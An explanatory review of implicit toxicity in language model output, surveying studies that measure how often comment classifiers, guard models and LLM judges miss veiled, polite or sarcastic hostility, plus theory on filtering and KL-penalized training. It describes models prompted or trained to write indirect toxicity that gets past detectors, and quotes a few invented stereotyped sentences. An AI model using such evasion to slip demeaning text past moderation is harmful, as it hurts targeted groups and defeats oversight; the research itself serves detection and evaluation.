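# Implicit toxicity in language model output and the classifiers that miss it

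## What implicit toxicity is and how classifiers score text

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, learns to write by predicting text. Most of that text comes from the web, which contains a lot of contemptuous writing, and models pick up some of the contempt. Developers want to know how often their models write hostile or demeaning text, which researchers call toxic, and to make it rarer. Since nobody can read millions of outputs, they usually use a toxicity classifier, a second model that takes in a text and returns a score or label for how likely it is to be toxic.

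Implicit toxicity is hostile or demeaning text whose harm a reader must infer. For example, "They're lovely people, and they do very well in jobs where someone else does the thinking" contains no rude words, and a reader sees the contempt only after working out what the speaker must believe about the group. In explicit toxicity, the hostility shows in the wording, as it does in slurs, threats and sentences like "Those people are idiots and nobody wants them here".

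Much of the research concerns hate speech, which is narrower than toxicity because it covers only attacks on people for characteristics such as race, religion or gender. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) gives a standard definition of implicit hate as coded or indirect language that disparages a protected group or person. It sorts implicit hate into six classes: grievance on behalf of a majority, incitement, claims of inferiority, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and veiled threats.

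### Ways of implying harm

What the reader infers is usually a short claim about a group. Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, write it as a target group, a relation and an attributed quality, so the invented sentence above would become "those people / are / unable to think for themselves". They also treat implicit hate and implied stereotypes as separate matters, since a message can be openly hateful and still leave its stereotype unsaid. Writers have several common ways of getting a reader to that claim without stating it:

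- A stereotype presented as fact ("that group has never been good with money") has the grammar of an observation. The reader needs to know that it is an old prejudice, or at least notice that it cannot be true of everyone in the group.
- A rhetorical question, such as "Has anyone checked whether they can read the form?", takes the insult for granted. The reader has to spot the assumption instead of answering the question.
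- Euphemism depends on knowing what the mild phrase stands for. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *ParsHate*, a set of 10,000 labelled Persian tweets, discuss one that asks its targets what colour of rope they prefer. The harm is invisible to anyone who does not connect the rope with hanging.
- Sarcasm requires some idea of what the speaker really thinks. ElSherief and colleagues include a tweet of mock horror that Disney will have to hire Americans, which is hard to read as an attack on non-white workers without knowing that it comes from a hate group.
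- Faint praise carries a low expectation. Surprise that a woman is studying engineering sounds friendly until the reader asks why it should be surprising.

*Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke et al., 2023) divides these requirements into features of language and knowledge from outside the text, including common sense, facts about the world and social norms. Politeness makes the inference even harder. *ToxiFrench* (2025) has a category for "deceptive benevolence", in which a hateful idea is phrased courteously or reasonably, and another for prejudice made to sound scientific. Both resemble the style developers train chatbots to use.

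People disagree more about implicitly toxic texts than about open abuse. Three native speakers labelled every tweet in ParsHate, and Bokaei and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. Kappa was 0.69 for whether a tweet was hateful, 0.51 for whether the hate was implicit, and 0.43 for hate that relied on a cultural or historical reference, mostly because the annotators did not all recognise the same allusions.

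It is also unclear how much toxic text is implicit. ElSherief and colleagues found 4,909 implicit tweets and 933 explicit ones, but they had already removed tweets with explicit keywords. Bokaei and colleagues found that only 7% of the hateful tweets in their sample were implicit. They drew half the sample at random and spread the rest across the range of a classifier's scores. We can't infer much from either share about the output of a language model.

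### From labelled comments to a score

To build a classifier of this sort, developers take a general text model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. The best documented case is Perspective API, a free scoring service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) first trained a network to restore missing stretches of text, using web pages and about 4.6 billion comments and messages. They then fine-tuned it on 38 million records that human annotators had labelled for toxicity. The resulting model takes a comment and returns a number between 0 and 1.

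The labels decide what that number can mean. For a public collection of news-site comments that Jigsaw released, VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that 3 to 10 people rated each comment. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, fine-tuned a classifier on the same kind of data, with the fraction of raters who called a comment toxic as the target. If that fraction is y and the classifier's score is p, training reduces the loss

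−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

which is smallest when p equals y. A comment that seven raters out of ten call toxic should therefore score about 0.7. Now take a backhanded compliment that only two in ten notice. The correct score, by the standard of the labels, is 0.2, and a larger network or longer training would only bring the classifier closer to it. Some misses, in other words, are faithful copies of what the raters missed.

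There is decent evidence for this. In *Capturing Covertly Toxic Speech via Crowdsourcing*, Nario, Lees and colleagues (2021) collected new ratings for news-site comments that at most 40% of the original raters had called toxic but that showed signs of an attack on an identity group. They gave the new raters fuller instructions, with questions to prompt reflection and a table of examples. The raters called the comment covertly offensive in 38% of the new ratings. The paper also reports that Perspective scored the remark about the woman engineer at 0.282 and "you are an idiot" at 0.98. Their own model, trained on the new labels, scored the engineer remark at 0.705, but on held-out comments it separated covertly toxic text from the rest only slightly better than chance.

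Someone has to choose a threshold to turn a score into a decision. The Coral Project's commenting system uses 0.8 by default, according to its documentation, *Toxic Comments*. A commenter whose text scores higher gets a warning and a chance to revise, and if the revision still scores too high, the software holds it for a moderator. Researchers often use 0.5 or 0.7. The remark about the engineer scores below all three thresholds.

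Researchers disagree about what a Perspective score of 0.7 means. Welbl and colleagues treat the scores as calibrated probabilities, so that 0.7 indicates more certainty than 0.5 but not greater severity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on data that was half toxic and half harmless, a mixture unlike any real collection. Both positions can be right, because the probability that a text is toxic depends on how common toxic texts are in the collection. A score of 0.7 on balanced data corresponds to odds of 7 to 3. If only 5% of the texts in another collection are toxic, and the texts are otherwise similar, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 5/95, which gives a probability of about 11%. The scores still rank the texts in the same order, but they can no longer be read as probabilities.

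### Comment classifiers, guard models and LLM judges

Comment classifiers, the oldest of three types of toxicity classifier, learn from ratings of online discussion and apply one fixed notion of toxicity. Perspective is one example. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably drive a participant out of the conversation. Perspective also separately scores insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and a few other attributes. It will close at the end of December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

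A polite stereotype can fail to meet either part of this definition, because it is not rude and most readers outside the group may see no reason to leave. The definition does not strictly exclude it, since a rater could still call it unreasonable or imagine how a member of the group would feel. The outcome depends on who is rating and how much they infer. Hartmann and colleagues report that the instructions to Perspective's raters were looser than the public definition, requiring only that a comment be rude or that it be likely to make a reader leave. They also report that Perspective scores a text without considering its conversation or its speaker, and reads only the first 501 characters. Welbl and colleagues, who adopted the definition for language model output, say that it leaves out harmful stereotypes and biases that appear only across many samples.

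Guard models are language models that developers fine-tune to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe under a written policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) credits Meta's Llama Guard with establishing the approach, and *TRACE* (2026) describes the Llama Guard models as classifiers that check both sides of a conversation against a set of risk categories. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 has 14 such categories and that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was trained on more than 1.19 million samples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduces a third label, "controversial", for texts on which reasonable policies differ.

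These policies cover many concerns besides toxicity, and guard models often disagree about the same text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found a kappa of only 0.30 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, and 0.34 between Llama Guard and another guard model, MD-Judge. A report that a guard model rated a text safe is therefore incomplete unless it names the model and the policy used.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to rate text for toxicity. It needs no special training, and its broad knowledge should help with allusions. *Improving Covert Toxicity Detection by Retrieving and Generating References* indirectly supports this expectation, because detection improved when the classifier received search results or a written interpretation along with the text. On ParsHate, two fine-tuned models did well on explicit hate but failed almost completely on implicit hate.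 Bokaei and colleagues also tested GPT-5 without fine-tuning, and implicit hate made up a smaller share of its misses. But knowledge can also produce false alarms, and GPT-5 flagged harmless metaphors.

### Counting errors

In a hypothetical example, people read 1,000 model outputs and judge 50 toxic, and a classifier then labels the same outputs.

| Human judgement | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
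|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Toxic | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 39 | 961 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of outputs that are toxic, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of toxic outputs that the classifier catches, here 20 of 50, or 40%. The miss rate is the share of toxic outputs that it doesn't catch, 60%. Wen and colleagues call this the attack success rate, as do other researchers who deliberately try to defeat classifiers (red-teaming). False positives are harmless texts that the classifier flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. The classifier flags 39 of the 1,000 outputs in total, so someone who saw only the bottom row would put the model's toxicity at 3.9%.

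Almost any classifier can look good if a report gives only its false positives or only its misses. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) includes a word list that produced no false positives in Hindi because it flagged nothing, so it also missed every case of implicit hate. The guard model PolyGuard missed under 6% of implicit hate in most languages but flagged more than half of the harmless comparison texts.

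A classifier's miss rate also depends on the texts it scores. Suppose that 25 of the 50 toxic outputs in the table are explicit and 25 are implicit, and that the classifier catches 18 of the explicit ones and 2 of the implicit ones. A second model also writes 50 toxic outputs per thousand, but all of them are implicit. At the same rates, the classifier would catch about 4 of them, and with the 19 false positives the measured toxicity would be 2.3%. The second model would appear much less toxic than the first, even though both produce toxic text at the same rate. Tests on real classifiers are needed to show how much the miss rates for explicit and implicit text differ in practice.

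### Where a score enters a model's life

Before training a language model, developers can score the documents in a corpus for toxicity and drop those above a threshold. During training, they can use the score as a reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to raise. After training, they can score the model's outputs and report the average or the share above a threshold. Among 223 papers that used Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues counted 29 that filtered training data with it and 61 that evaluated language models.

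In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a batch of prompts, a scoring program gives each reply a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. This cycle repeats many times. Detoxification is any change to training or decoding that aims to make a model's output less toxic. When it is done with reinforcement learning, the reward could be as simple as one minus the toxicity score.

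A model under this pressure may drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers commonly subtract a KL penalty. Training then raises

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model),

where the KL term is the average, over the trained model's own replies, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each reply is now than it was at the start. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two models' habits diverge. The coefficient β sets the price: a high value keeps the model close to where it began, and a low one lets it follow the reward further. Wen and colleagues give the usual reason for including the term, which is to limit over-optimization of the reward. The penalty has no information about harm, though. If the starting model already writes polite stereotypes, it can go on writing them at no cost in KL.

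## Tests of classifiers on toxic text written by language models

Wen and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether classifiers catch implicit toxicity in a chatbot's replies. In 2023 they told GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, to answer 311 messages in ways that were toxic only by implication. Three people read each reply with the message it answered and judged the reply toxic or harmless. Five classifiers then labelled the same replies. Two were public services, Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation. Two were versions of RoBERTa, a small text model, that the researchers fine-tuned on existing collections of toxic text. The fifth was OpenAI's Davinci003, which they used as an LLM judge.

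They also ran the classifiers on four older collections. Offensive Twitter contains tweets with openly offensive keywords. ToxiGen contains implicitly hateful statements about minority groups, written by an earlier model, GPT-3. Latent Hatred is the set of tweets that ElSherief and colleagues took from hate groups. BAD (Bot-Adversarial Dialogue) contains conversations in which crowd workers tried to provoke chatbots into saying something toxic. The two RoBERTa classifiers were trained on ToxiGen and BAD. The table gives miss rates as percentages.

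| Texts | Perspective | OpenAI Moderation | ToxiGen classifier | BAD classifier | Davinci003 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Offensive Twitter | 14.10 | 73.20 | 14.40 | 1.90 | 6.20 |
| ToxiGen | 72.28 | 67.93 | 33.97 | 20.92 | 9.24 |
| Latent Hatred | 72.92 | 74.64 | 42.14 | 16.09 | 11.37 |
| BAD | 76.77 | 82.11 | 55.28 | 24.85 | 26.25 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo replies | 96.69 | 96.69 | 75.14 | 64.09 | 58.47 |

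Perspective already missed 72% to 73% of the older implicit hate, so it had little room to get worse on the chatbot's replies. Davinci003's miss rate changed far more, rising from 9% and 11% on the older implicit-hate sets to 58% on the replies. GPT-3.5-turbo did somewhat better on its own writing, missing 31.2% of its implicitly toxic replies in a preliminary check.

OpenAI's Moderation does not fit the pattern. It missed about the same share of tweets with offensive keywords (73%) as of implicit hate, so subtlety alone can't explain its 97% miss rate. Perhaps its policy covers less than what the raters counted as toxic.

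The replies also cover different subjects from the older hate collections. ToxiGen and Latent Hatred are about groups, but only 34% of GPT-3.5-turbo's toxic replies expressed unfairness or discrimination. Another 33% were rude to the user, 22% agreed with something toxic in the user's message, and 11% gave slanted opinions on sensitive topics. A classifier trained on statements about minorities is unlikely to recognise most of this. Some of the rise in miss rates may therefore come from the change of subject rather than better concealment, but the table doesn't show how much.

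The last row also doesn't show what share of a chatbot's toxic output classifiers miss in ordinary use, because the model had instructions to be toxic and the messages came from BAD, where people were trying to provoke a chatbot. The rates count only the replies that the raters called toxic, about 57% of the total or roughly 180 texts. With so few texts, Davinci003's 58% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. There are no false-positive rates to compare with the miss rates.

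Wen and colleagues then trained another model, LLaMA-13B, to favour indirect hostility. The BAD classifier's miss rate on its toxic replies rose from 64.29% to 90.16%, and Davinci003's rose from 58.34% to 62.85%. The training signal included the BAD classifier's score, which helps explain why that classifier's miss rate rose so much. Davinci003 was not used in the training, and the sample is too small to establish that its 4.5-point rise was more than chance.

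### Hiring conversations with no request for hostility

A model that writes veiled insults on request might never write one otherwise. In *They are uncultured*, Dammu, Jung and colleagues (2024) tested this with prompts that did not ask for anything harmful. They gave eight models the opening of a conversation between two colleagues about a job applicant and had each model write the rest. The job was software developer, doctor, nurse or teacher. In half of the conversations, the colleagues were White and the applicant was Black. In the other half, the colleagues were Brahmins and the applicant was a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of the Indian caste hierarchy. There were 30 conversations for each combination of model, job and pair of groups, or 1,920 in total.

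The researchers looked for seven kinds of covert harm, most of which they took from social psychology:

- *Categorisation threat* means judging or stereotyping the applicant by group.
- *Morality threat* presents the group as immoral or as breaking rules.
- *Competence threat* presents it as incapable.
- *Realistic threat* treats the group as a danger to the colleagues' safety, prosperity or resources.
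- *Symbolic threat* treats it as a danger to their values.
- *Disparagement* ranks the applicant's group below the colleagues' own.
- *Opportunity harm* lowers the applicant's chance of the job because of group membership.

At least one of these appeared in 69% of the conversations about caste and 48% of those about race. All six open models produced them in both kinds of conversation. GPT-3.5-turbo produced them only for caste, and GPT-4-Turbo rarely produced any. Perspective's scores were mostly below 0.3, the level at which its documentation recommends sending a text for human review. Detoxify, an open comment classifier, gave scores close to zero, and a tool that measures politeness rated the conversations as moderately to highly polite.

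This is good evidence that a model can write covertly hostile text without being asked to. It is much weaker evidence of how often that would happen in a real hiring tool. To make group identity salient, the opening lines named the colleagues' group and had them bring up the applicant's. A conversation that opens with a remark about someone's caste is likely to stay on the subject.

The frequencies also depend mainly on labels from GPT-4-Turbo. Three of the researchers rated 100 conversations by hand, tried 31 versions of the labelling instructions on the model, and kept the version that agreed best with their ratings. Its accuracy ranged from 76% for disparagement to 93% for categorisation threat. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same 100 conversations to choose the instructions and to measure accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo was also one of the eight models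 tested, and it was the least toxic according to its own labels.

The study reports the distribution of Perspective's scores but no miss rate. The distribution covers every conversation, including the roughly 42% in which GPT-4-Turbo found no harm and a low score was correct. Perspective also has a limit of 501 characters, while the conversations could run to 512 tokens, or around 2,000 characters of English, so the worst lines of a long conversation may have had no effect on its score.

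### Guard models and newer judges

Most of the classifiers in these two studies predate guard models. In *BiasGuard*, Fan, Chen and Liu (2025) tested newer classifiers on the data that Wen and colleagues had released. Llama Guard 3 labelled 34.6% of the texts correctly, Google's guard model ShieldGemma 27.3%, and OpenAI's Moderation 25.5%. These accuracy figures cover both toxic and harmless texts, so they don't measure recall. But each system wrongly flagged at most 1% of all the texts, so nearly all of its errors were misses.

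GPT-4o, used as an LLM judge, was right 54.25% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 75% when the researchers gave it written rules for what counts as bias, while its false alarms rose only from 5.0% to 5.6% of the texts. Some of its misses therefore came from not having the standard that the raters applied. A model can recognize an insinuation and still label it safe if its instructions don't say that insinuations count as bias.

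*HatePrototypes* (2025) points the same way for small guard models. It reports results as F1, a score that combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are toxic:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the previous section's hypothetical table of 1,000 outputs, the classifier caught 20 of 50 toxic texts and flagged 39 texts in all, so its F1 was about 0.45. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for toxic texts and the F1 for harmless ones. Random labels on a balanced set give a macro-F1 of about 0.5. The smallest Llama Guard 3 model, with one billion parameters, had a macro-F1 of 0.52 on a collection of posts with implied social bias, and another guard model, BLOOMz-Guard, had 0.49 on a corpus of implicit hate.

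The researchers then classified each text by comparing its internal representation in the guard model with typical representations of hateful and harmless examples, instead of using the model's own verdict. The scores rose to 0.70 and 0.61. Apparently the models represent something about implicit hate that is not reflected in their verdicts.

The weakness extends beyond hate speech. Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, included Llama Guard 3 in a test that drew on twelve English datasets of stereotypes, gendered views of occupations, and hateful or toxic text. They conclude that guard models are effective for moderating AI systems but miss subtle social bias in text. Fan and colleagues' results agree. On their other four collections, including ToxiGen, Llama Guard 3 classified only 49% to 58% of the texts correctly.

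*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. It covers what discourse researchers call soft hate, which is text that argues in reasonable language for blaming or excluding a group, usually by appealing to shared values such as safety or tradition. The wording isn't abusive, and readers infer the hostile conclusion themselves.

The researchers started from 4,745 hateful social-media posts and used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to turn the position behind each post into a soft argument. They made three versions of every argument. The plain version names the group, the second refers to it only indirectly, and the veiled version obscures both the group and the hostility in the style of a casual post. This lets them compare a classifier's results across different wordings of the same position. The table shows miss rates in per cent for five of the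 twelve systems they tested.

| System | Original posts | Plain argument | Indirect group | Veiled post |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 28.8 | 83.5 | 94.8 | 99.4 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 17.8 | 38.9 | 63.0 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 42.1 | 72.3 | 29.2 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17.0 | 64.3 | 81.6 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.4 | 29.6 | 50.6 | 50.2 |

On average, the twelve systems missed 23% of the original posts, 57% of the plain arguments and 79% of the veiled posts. Unusually, Qwen3Guard caught more of the texts that hinted at a group than of the original abuse. The guard models tested have only one to four billion parameters, and larger ones might do better. GPT-5-mini was clearly better than any of the guard models tested on the original posts and the plain arguments, but it missed half of the veiled posts.

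The gap between the original posts and the arguments comes partly from how Su and colleagues chose the texts. They included an original post only if more than seven of eleven detectors flagged it, and some of those detectors were guard models from the table. This lowers the miss rates in the first column. They included the soft arguments only if two other classifiers failed to flag them, which probably raises the miss rates in the remaining columns. This selection has less effect on the comparison between plain and veiled versions.

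Su and colleagues conclude that small general models recognise hostility but miss veiled posts because they fail to reconstruct the reasoning that leads to the hostility. When the unstated premise of each argument was added to the text, the miss rate of one such model, Qwen3-4B, on veiled posts fell from 77% to 8%. Wen and colleagues had similarly noticed that Davinci003 recognised toxic replies once the researchers added their own analysis of the hints.

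The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is weaker than it looks. The premise is an explicit claim that the group does harm, so adding it turns an implicit text into an explicit one, and models have done better on explicit texts in every test so far. A better experiment would also add premises to harmless arguments and count the false alarms.

*Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the newest models in any of these tests. GPT-5.4 missed 67% of indirect toxic texts in Chinese, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 65% and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 79%. All 1,055 texts were replies to a comment or question, which the human raters saw but the detectors did not. Since this context often shows who the target is, some of the misses reflect missing information and might disappear in a chatbot product, where the moderation system can read the whole conversation.

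The texts were also unusually difficult, because they came from a model trained to be indirect and to get past a detector. On five public collections of toxic Chinese text, the same three models missed between 40% and 68%. Indirectness therefore increased the miss rate by less than the headline figures suggest, since the models already missed much of the toxic text in these collections.

Kang and colleagues sorted the texts by the kind of post each had started from, and those from sarcastic posts were the hardest to detect. GPT-5.4 missed 83% of them, compared with 51% of those from direct attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same difference.

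Larger and generally more capable models did not always miss fewer of the indirect texts. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, missed 45%, fewer than any of the three large commercial models. DeepSeek-R1 missed 42%. Within the Qwen3 family, the 14-billion-parameter version missed more than both smaller and larger versions. Without false-positive rates, readers cannot tell whether the models with fewer misses detect Chinese insinuation better or flag more text of every kind.

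### Where classifiers do well

Some tests on text from language models give much better results. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study that had collected about 7,800 texts about 34 identity groups from six models. Some prompts asked for negative statements and others for neutral or positive ones, and people had labelled the results as hateful or not. Most of the eight or so detectors in the new study reached an F1 of about 0.8. Perspective missed 13% of the hateful texts, compared with 97% in the test by Wen and colleagues.

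The two results are compatible because the texts are so different. Most of the hate in this kind of dataset comes from jailbroken models, which users have manipulated into ignoring their safety training. Jailbroken output tends to contain profanity, which a comment classifier should catch. Wen and colleagues instead asked for toxic text without profanity.

The choice of threshold also affects the results. Becker and colleagues gave each detector the threshold that produced its highest F1 on the same texts, an advantage that nobody has with new material. These thresholds still worked poorly for hate against gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts and wrongly flagged 508, many of which merely contained the word "gay", so only about one flag in seven was correct. A classifier can therefore miss polite contempt for a group while flagging people who say they are happy to belong to it.

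Becker and colleagues also report that detectors did much worse on text from GPT-4 than on text from GPT-3.5, and they conclude that detectors need to adapt to newer models. Perspective's F1 was 0.93 on GPT-3.5 texts and 0.61 on GPT-4 texts. But F1 depends on how common hateful texts are, and 1,079 of the 1,501 GPT-3.5 texts that counted were hateful, compared with 312 of the 1,038 GPT-4 texts. Much of the difference in Perspective's scores could come from this alone, since a classifier that flagged every text would have an F1 of 0.84 on the GPT-3.5 texts and 0.46 on the GPT-4 texts.

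The same caution applies to the finding that detectors do better on text from language models than on text from people. Perspective's F1 on a collection of human-written hate speech was 0.48, but that collection has its own mixture of hateful and harmless texts.

Becker and colleagues' more important result may be that some newer models produced no hateful text when given the old prompts, including the old jailbreaks. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced none in 1,836 attempts each, and refused most of the time. The current version of GPT-4 also produced none, but Mistral-Instruct, an open model, produced 1,253 hateful texts in the same number of attempts. Safety training has evidently removed a lot of open hate from some models. The prompts were not designed to elicit stereotypes or insinuation, so the result does not show how much implicit toxicity remains.

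### How far to trust the human labels

Every miss rate depends on raters' judgement that the text was toxic. If the raters are wrong, or if reasonable people disagree, some of the recorded misses aren't misses. This objection is serious for implicit toxicity, where the harm lies in an inference that not every reader makes.

Researchers usually report how far their raters agreed. Dammu and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha, which is

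α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Like kappa, alpha is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Their alpha was 0.717, so their three raters disagreed a little over a quarter as much as they would have by chance. All three gave the same rating 63% of the time, and at least two did so 94% of the time. Kang and colleagues report alphas between 0.78 and 0.83 for five-point ratings of harmfulness, indirectness and two other qualities. Wen and colleagues describe their raters' agreement only as moderate to substantial, which by the usual convention means a kappa from 0.41 to 0.80.

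These agreement scores are respectable for a subjective task, and higher than the 0.51 that Bokaei and colleagues found for whether a Persian tweet's hate was implicit. But agreement partly depends on who the raters are and how they prepared. The raters in the study by Dammu and colleagues were three of its authors, who had helped write the definitions and had discussed difficult examples beforehand. The team included people with experience of the caste system, which ought to make them better at recognising allusions to it but also makes them unlike the general public. Wen and colleagues hired students of English through an annotation company, and Kang and colleagues used three people with a background in Chinese linguistics.

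The crowd workers who labelled the training data for comment classifiers mostly had less time and looser instructions than the people who labelled the test data. They may also have missed insults that rest on a stereotype, either because they believed the stereotype or because they had never heard of it. Since comment classifiers learn to reproduce such ratings, much of what these tests measure may be the difference between careful and hurried readers, though the text the classifiers miss is still harmful.

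Su and colleagues provide the best evidence on disputed cases, because they had three annotators check a sample of 500 arguments in all three versions. A majority agreed that the text was soft hate for 85% of the plain arguments, 76% of those with an indirect reference to the group, and 64% of the veiled posts. Annotators had already vetted the plain arguments once, but 15% of the arguments failed this second check. More than a third of the veiled posts that the benchmark counts as hateful did not seem hateful to most of the annotators. In 32% of the veiled posts, they couldn't tell which group was the target.

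We can work out how much this matters. Suppose that a classifier flags a share f of the texts and that only a share v of them are really hateful. Its recall is highest if every flag falls on a hateful text, and lowest if it flags all the harmless ones first. So the true recall lies between

(f − (1 − v)) / v and f / v,

as long as f is no larger than v and no smaller than 1 − v. GPT-5-mini flagged 49.8% of the veiled posts, and v is 0.64, assuming that the sample is representative. Its true miss rate is then somewhere between 22% and 78%, where the benchmark gives 50%. The lower part of that range seems more likely, since a text that most people find harmless is probably one that the classifier tends to pass as well. For Llama Guard 3, which flagged 0.6%, the dispute changes nothing. Even if every one of its flags was right, it missed 99% of the posts that people did find hateful.

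The same reasoning applies to the replies from GPT-3.5-turbo. If a third of the 180 or so toxic replies were really harmless and every classifier had correctly passed them, Perspective's miss rate would only fall from 97% to about 95%, while Davinci003's would fall from 58% to about 38%. The comment classifiers catch almost nothing of this kind even after allowing for disputed labels. But disputed labels make a large difference to the estimates for good LLM judges, which should have much wider margins of error than the papers give them.

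Some disagreements over whether a text is toxic are more about policy than about what a classifier can detect. One of the target groups in SoftHateBench is "elites", and GPT-5-mini caught only 20% of the plain arguments against them, compared with 85% of those against gay and lesbian people. Many definitions of hate speech would not protect elites as a group, so a classifier that passes such texts may be applying its policy correctly. Su and colleagues found that politics and social class were the hardest areas overall, and suggest that hostility there often resembles legitimate debate. For example, the same argument for restricting immigration may be a respectable position or a way of insulting immigrants.

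Missing context also leads to disputes. One example in the paper by Kang and colleagues is about employers who pass over women, and without more context a reader could just as easily take it as a complaint about discrimination as an instance of it. A detector that sees only the text has to guess, and could reasonably classify it as harmless.

Human readers can tell the hateful texts from harmless ones, as these tests require. Su and colleagues also produced matching arguments that favour the same groups, and mixed them with hateful ones. The majority vote of their annotators agreed with the intended label in 86% of cases. On a similar mixture, GPT-5-mini was right 73% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.1 62%, and GPT-OSS 55%. If the two kinds of text were equally common, 55% is not much better than guessing. This test is probably the fairest measure of the gap between people and LLM judges in any of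 these studies, because it includes harmless texts and a model can't do well by flagging everything.

Rating toxic text is slow and unpleasant work for people, so researchers increasingly give part of it to an LLM judge. Becker and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label their new texts, and on 900 that people also labelled, it agreed with the human label 88% of the time. On the older texts it agreed 86% of the time, and most of its errors were harmless texts it called hateful. It also did worse there for some groups than for others, with an F1 of 0.96 for texts about Christians but 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for texts about Black people. These differences affect the scores of any detector measured against such labels. The ranking of detectors can also change. TweetHate, a classifier trained on tweets, did best on the texts with human labels, but OpenAI's own moderation model came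 first on every measure on the texts GPT-5-mini had labelled. Becker and colleagues suspect this is because the judge and the detector came from the same company.

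## What theory predicts when a classifier score is optimized

A miss rate measures a classifier's errors on a fixed set of texts. When developers filter or train with the classifier's score, they change which texts the model produces, so the errors have effects that the miss rate doesn't measure. Basic probability theory predicts most of these effects.

### Filtering by score

The simplest use of a score is a hard filter, which discards every output above a threshold. Let p be the prevalence of toxic text, s the classifier's recall and f its false positive rate. Of all outputs, a share p(1 − s) is toxic and gets through, and a share (1 − p)(1 − f) is harmless and gets through. The toxic share of what passes is therefore

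p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

With the error rates in the earlier hypothetical table of 1,000 outputs, a filter would lower the toxic share from 5% to 3.1%.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. A filter multiplies the odds that a text is toxic by (1 − s)/(1 − f), so it helps only if it discards toxic texts at a higher rate than harmless ones. This applies to each kind of toxicity separately. Suppose again that the classifier catches 18 of 25 explicit outputs and 2 of 25 implicit ones. Filtering cuts explicit toxicity from 2.5% of outputs to 0.7%, but implicit toxicity only from 2.5% to 2.4%. The implicit share of toxic text therefore rises from half to 77%.

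Perspective caught about 3% of the implicitly toxic replies in the test by Wen and colleagues. A filter with that recall and a 2% false positive rate would lower the odds of this kind of toxicity by about 1%. With a 5% false positive rate, it would slightly raise them. Running the same filter again would remove nothing more, because every remaining text has already passed it.

### Training with a KL penalty

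Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is a softer version of the same thing. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the starting model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. For a given prompt, the best possible model under the penalized objective gives each output y the probability

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

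where π₀(y) is the output's starting probability, r(y) is its reward, β is the penalty coefficient, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why, consider moving a little probability from one output to another. The objective changes in proportion to the difference between the two outputs in

r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

At the optimum, no such move can improve the objective, so this quantity must be the same for every output. Solving for π(y) gives the formula. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) presents the same proof in the standard form, with a Lagrange multiplier.

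Dividing the formula for one output, a, by the formula for another, b, removes Z:

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β).

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the two outputs keep their starting odds. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) derive this for image generators in *GARDO*, where it is a problem because a good image that starts out rare stays rare. For toxicity, a harmless text and an implicitly toxic text with the same score keep their relative odds, however small β is. Korbak and colleagues point out that a hard filter, which bans some texts outright, also leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining texts unchanged.

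Here is an example with invented numbers. A model's outputs are 6% explicitly toxic, 4% implicitly toxic and 90% harmless. The classifier gives explicit texts a score of 0.9 and all other texts 0.05. The reward is minus the score, and β is 0.2. Before normalization, the three kinds of text have these weights:

- explicit: 0.06 × exp(−4.5) = 0.0007
- implicit: 0.04 × exp(−0.25) = 0.0312
- harmless: 0.90 × exp(−0.25) = 0.7009

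Dividing by their sum, 0.7327, gives 0.09% explicit, 4.25% implicit and 95.7% harmless.

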